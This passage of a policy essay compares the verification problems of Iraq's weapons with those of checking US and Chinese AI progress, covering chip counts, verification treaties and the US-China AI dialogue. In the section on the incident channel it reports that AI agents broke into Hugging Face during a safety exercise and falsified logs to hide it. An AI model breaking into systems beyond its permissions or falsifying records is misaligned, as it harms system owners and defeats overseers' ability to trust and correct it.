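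In June 2026 there was briefly a plan that could have given an Iranian denial some credibility. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian outlet Tabnak's Persian version of the agency's November report, describes a memorandum that Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed on 17 June. A final agreement was to settle what would happen to the enriched uranium, including by diluting it in Iran under the agency's supervision.

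A government that wanted a bomb would be much less willing to dilute its best material than to say it had no plans to use it. The agency could also have compared the amount diluted with the 440.9 kilograms in its records, a comparison UNSCOM could never make for Iraq's anthrax. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. In mid-November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met.

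## Foreign AI progress that outsiders cannot verify

Nobody can measure a country's progress in artificial intelligence (AI) the way the IAEA once measured Iran's uranium, and no treaty gives foreign inspectors the right to check it. This matters most for the United States and China, whose companies build the strongest AI systems.

Iraq suggests that a country unable to check how far a rival's AI has advanced, or whether the rival has stopped, may keep developing its own out of fear, whatever the rival does. For that to happen, the country must be acting on its beliefs about the rival, those beliefs must stay much the same whether the rival is racing or has quit, and the country must be willing to slow down if it felt safer. Iraq is good evidence that such beliefs can last for years. It is weaker evidence for the last condition, since several American policies toward Iraq had other purposes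 and might have continued anyway.

This lesson about AI is an inference, since no prominent scholar or official appears to have drawn it from Iraq. People debating AI policy do cite the war, but to make a different point. The attacks of September 2001 strengthened people who already wanted to remove Saddam, and an AI disaster might likewise strengthen a group that already has plans. Critics of the American race with China have also compared it to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs ended that scare because analysts could count the launchers, whereas Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting".

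Fear of a rival's AI could also reinforce itself in a way that fear of Iraq did not. The United States responded to the threat of Iraqi anthrax with sanctions, air patrols and vaccines. If it responds to the threat of Chinese AI by building its own faster, China has more reason to do the same. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if American talk of a race gains acceptance.

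### What outsiders can see

A company trains an AI model by using large numbers of specialized chips to adjust billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model performs well. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and test the models.

Such tests roughly show how far behind China is. The Cipher Brief, an American national security outlet, reported in 2026 that some assessments put open Chinese models three to six months behind the most advanced American ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, acknowledged a gap of that size when it released its V4 model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, put the gap closer to seven months.

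A published model shows only the minimum its maker can do, because the maker may have a better one it hasn't released. Carlos Perez, of the security firm TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that outsiders have "limited visibility" into the models China keeps private, and that the real gap between American and Chinese models could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. It could be larger if American companies are holding back stronger models, or if Chinese models do better on public tests than in real work. Rendall and colleagues consider current assessments of AI capabilities in general "imprecise, lacking in scientific rigour, and frequently off target".

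The supply of chips is another clue, but outsiders do not have a full count. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but it has loosened the rules several times and now allows some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200. Huawei also makes chips in China, and its Ascend 910C is comparable to the top American products, according to an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). Some restricted American chips reached China too. The House Select Committee on China concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had relied on them at least in part, according to The Cipher Brief. A count of licensed sales alone would therefore have been too low.

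Military use is harder to judge. China is deploying autonomous drones quickly and writing drone swarms into its doctrine, and in February 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies. But armies need years to turn a new technology into an advantage in battle, so a model's test scores are weak evidence about the weapons or staff work that may depend on it. The defense analyst Paul Scharre called the military contest an "adoption competition" in a podcast interview with Rodriguez, and noted that AI takes up only about 1 percent of the American defense budget.

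The US intelligence agencies published their annual threat assessment on 18 March 2026. The Cipher Brief reported that they called China "the most capable competitor in this field" and said that it aimed to displace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030 through a coordinated national strategy. China's government had publicly set that target in a 2017 plan. The assessment of China's general ambitions is therefore better supported than the Iraq estimate of October 2002. The plan does not show how far China has advanced toward those ambitions in private.

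### Mistakes in both directions

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built with much less money and computing infrastructure than leading American models required. The company credited improved algorithms, among other things. R1 shocked financial markets and the technology industry. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, which suggested that the intelligence agencies had not properly warned them, according to a passage from The Cipher Brief in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

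This was an underestimate, like the November 1990 estimate of Iraq's nuclear work. But Iraq had hidden its program, whereas DeepSeek had openly released another strong model, V3, weeks before R1. American officials seem to have paid too little attention to a company that was publishing its work. They also had reason to think that export controls were holding China back, and they could not have learned from counting chips how much DeepSeek would get out of each one.

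AI Frontiers gives a hypothetical example of the opposite mistake. American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is making rapid progress in AI, but the chips are for a planned national cloud computing service. The United States sabotages the project, and China retaliates. American analysts misread Iraq's tanker trucks in 2002 in much the same way.

The example is a response to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They expect rivals to sabotage any country's bid to dominate through superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. The threat of sabotage is supposed to deter such bids, but it can do so only if each country can tell a bid from ordinary business in time. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions the common assumption that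 great powers will see clearly how fast their rivals are advancing and recognize the critical point before superintelligence arrives.

AI Frontiers doubts that outsiders could verify a country's AI progress, partly because progress may come in sudden jumps and partly because many companies work at many sites. Beijing may also know more about unreleased American models than Washington knows about unreleased Chinese ones, because American companies have been lax about security, while Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate and must assist their government on request. China's habit of publishing model weights partly makes up for this difference.

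### Whether China is racing

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it described as AI at least as good as people at every mental task. Lovely's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the commission's evidence "threadbare".

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that "China does not appear to be racing towards AGI". Most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close or that current methods would be enough to reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national goal. They wanted to spread existing AI through the economy, hoping to make China less dependent on cheap exports. Their policies mostly supported this. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw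 no sign of major investment in a Chinese Manhattan Project.

Some of this evidence would not persuade a suspicious reader, because a government with a secret AGI program might publish the same plans and let its advisers express the same doubts. The absence of a visible giant project is better evidence, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, which are much harder to hide than a few shells. But an AGI effort could grow inside companies that already run large data centers for other purposes, and from outside it might look like ordinary expansion.

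Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also argued that the real race to AGI was among American companies, which used "the spectre of Chinese AGI" to justify it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, gives examples. In 2018 Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, warned the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them government patronage.

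A company can profit from a true warning. Transformer itself accepts that some people who warn of a race sincerely believe in it. Knowing who gains from the story helps explain why it spread so easily in Washington, but judging its accuracy requires evidence about Chinese policy.

Other writers consider the competition real. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, with only money and physical limits to slow them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of the competing companies, has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time to make the technology safe. Both men have a financial interest in the subject,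 Amodei through his company and Aschenbrenner through an investment fund he manages that is built around AI's growth.

These positions overlap more than they seem to. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that the two countries will compete over AI for now. The March 2026 threat assessment, as reported, describes a contest for economic and military leadership that does not depend on China pursuing AGI. The narrower claim, that China is trying to reach AGI first and use it to dominate the world, has much less support. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still found it "far from clear" that the countries were racing to superintelligence. They saw neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and wrote that China was not obviously trying to win a race to superintelligence, "at any rate in public".

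Evidence about what China is doing now would not reassure everyone. Aschenbrenner assumed that the Chinese Communist Party would recognize the importance of AGI later, and nothing an inspector could find today would rule that out. In Debs and Monteiro's theory of the Iraq war, a government may likewise fight over a program that its rival has not yet begun.

American policy also suggests that fear of China can lead to different responses. Under President Joe Biden, officials cited the race with China as a reason to restrict its access to chips. Under Trump, the race has been used to argue for looser rules on American companies, while his administration has allowed China to buy better chips. Rendall and colleagues see the chip sales as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Since the belief can be used to support such different policies, it may do less to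 sustain AI development than to help people argue for what they already wanted.

### What verification could check

Several recent papers discuss how countries could verify an agreement to limit AI. Most of the practical proposals concern hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would ban large-scale training and create an international body to check how countries use their chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers ways to check compliance with such limits and how a government might evade them.

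| Method | What it could check | Could it show that work had stopped? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing published models | The least that a developer can do | No |
| Counting chips | How much computing power a country has declared | No, unless the chips are gone or locked away |
| Monitoring data centers from outside | Whether a site is running, and roughly how hard | Yes, if the site has shut down; otherwise no |
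| Limiting the links between chips | Whether a site is equipped for a large training run | For large runs at monitored sites only |
| Inspecting training runs | Whether a declared run matches its description | Only for the runs that inspectors know about |

Counting chips would resemble the material balance that UNSCOM tried to draw up for Iraq's shells. The chips a country made or imported would have to equal those in use, in storage, broken or sold abroad. Inspectors could start with better records than Iraq's if manufacturers tracked each chip from the factory on. But small errors would still matter. If a country had two million advanced chips and the count was off by one percent, the missing 20,000 could fill ten undeclared data centers of 2,000 chips each, or they might never have existed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that inspectors may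 be unable to ignore data centers with only hundreds or low thousands of chips, because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites.

A complete count would still not show what the chips were doing. An observer outside a data center can measure its electricity use, its heat and the data passing in and out. According to the draft treaty, these measurements should provide "some clues about operations". If a data center uses almost no electricity, its chips are clearly not training a model. Heavy use is harder to interpret, because the chips could be training a new model or answering customers' questions with an existing one (inference), and the operators might disguise one as the other.

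If a limit made the connections between groups of chips slow enough, a data center could still serve customers but would be poorly suited to training a large model. A large training run usually needs thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, whereas a much smaller group can answer a question by itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this limit harder to fake than other simple measures of chip use, and probably feasible with existing technology, but notes many drawbacks. A training method that needed less communication would weaken the limit.

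Inspecting a training run would reveal the most. In principle, a developer could save copies of the model as it trained and let inspectors repeat a few steps to see whether they got the same result. That could confirm that the declared data and methods had produced the declared model, but it would not reveal another run at an undeclared site. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors could similarly check Iraq's declared uranium without discovering its enrichment program.

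Even with full access, inspectors might not know what a model could do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares this problem with inspections under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. A banned Soviet missile looked the same from the outside as a permitted one, but the two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation. No similar measurement can show that an AI model is harmless. Researchers are studying how models work internally, but their methods do not yet give conclusive evidence that the whole field would accept.

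*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is more pessimistic and calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable". It points out that people can copy a model's weights instantly and train models in secret, and that testing for dangerous abilities means building the very systems an agreement would restrict. This is a strong objection to any agreement that requires a country to give up an existing model, because nobody could prove that the last copy was gone. It is a weaker objection to a limit on new models that need huge data centers, because outsiders can find the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment.

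Inspectors could therefore confirm a halt to some kinds of AI work more easily than others. They might verify that no large training runs were taking place at known data centers. They would find it much harder to show that a company had not kept an advanced model in storage, or that researchers had stopped looking for better algorithms, which often take few chips to test. Iraq likewise gave up its weapons but kept its scientists and some of their documents. A limit based on hardware could also become less effective over time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available machines, even if an agreement restricts large data centers.

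States would also have to accept the inspections, which might expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that this makes arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses look alike and AI is spreading throughout the economy. It argues that controls on superintelligence have a better chance, because superintelligence should be distinguishable from most civilian work and won't be part of any country's economy until someone builds it. That may be too optimistic, since American companies are pursuing AGI with much the same chips, staff and methods they use for their commercial products.

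Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by specialists, also doubts that traditional arms control could manage a race to AGI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers what a country could do without arms control. If the United States were leading, it might try to convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage in AI against them. The rivals would need to trust it only enough to prefer waiting to a preventive war. But they would still have to judge American intentions, and investigators found intentions the hardest part of the Iraqi case to establish.

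### The US-China dialogue

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The United States calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry called it a dialogue on AI and said only that it "respects" the American wording.

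The White House did not say when the planned US-China channel for AI incidents would open, which incidents would count or what each government would have to tell the other, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology news site. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested it could cover cases in which an AI agent, a system that acts on its own, breaks into computers in either country. This has already happened within the United States, where nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs.

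Triolo said both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

The most recent public account came from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted him on 11 November as saying that the United States had begun the work "by establishing a new dialogue with China". He expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology.

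None of this would let either country verify the other's progress. Each government would choose what to report, and the other could not tell whether silence meant that nothing had happened. The channel could still prevent a misunderstanding if, for example, one country's runaway agent attacked the other's hospitals and the attack looked like a deliberate strike. But an honest warning might also reveal how capable the system was, so both governments will probably be most reluctant to report the most serious incidents.

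### Where the comparison with Iraq fails

The most obvious difference from Iraq is that China's AI effort exists. In 2002, American agencies were wrong about whether Iraq had weapons at all. American officials can be wrong about how advanced China's unreleased models are, or what its leaders plan to do with them, but anyone can download a Chinese model and see that China has a strong industry. China also hasn't claimed to have stopped developing AI, so nobody has had to decide whether to believe such a claim. Iraq's problem of telling the truth and not being believed would arise only if a country agreed to pause and then had to prove that it had.

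China also has less reason to hide its successes. *The Tragedy of Productivity* notes that countries gain prestige from leading in AI, whereas chemical and biological weapons are strongly stigmatized. Chinese companies release models partly to win users and influence abroad. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke expected the government to keep supporting this because it brings China goodwill and lets it benefit from what others build on its models. If China stopped publishing, foreigners would lose their best evidence and might assume the worst, although a company might just have decided to charge for its work.

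Commercial rivalry is the main reason to doubt that fear of China sustains American AI. The leading companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars, partly to beat one another. By comparison, the Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, according to Transformer. If inspectors proved that every Chinese laboratory had closed, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still compete for the same customers. They might find it easier to raise money with fewer competitors.

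Proof that China had stopped might have more effect on regulation. Companies and the Trump administration have argued that strict rules would let China win, and they could hardly keep making that argument. With similar proof about Iraq, some of the policies that fear of Iraq supported would have lost public backing faster than they lost their other purposes. An essay collection from the Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, also criticizes the race narrative, saying it hides the political and economic choices that shape AI.

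War is also a less likely response than it was with Iraq. China has nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States attacking it to stop what looks like harmless research. They do not rule out an attack if one country seemed about to gain a decisive advantage. They add that Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war. Even so, an American president who wrongly suspected China would face far greater dangers in acting than Bush did in 2003.

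The Iraqi case can make people too ready to dismiss alarming estimates. American agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear work in 1990, and American officials underestimated DeepSeek before January 2025. An analyst who had learned from Iraq only to assume that rivals are weaker than they look would have been wrong about DeepSeek's R1 model. McGuire said at the Council on Foreign Relations that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, and a breakthrough in algorithms might not show in satellite photographs or chip sales.
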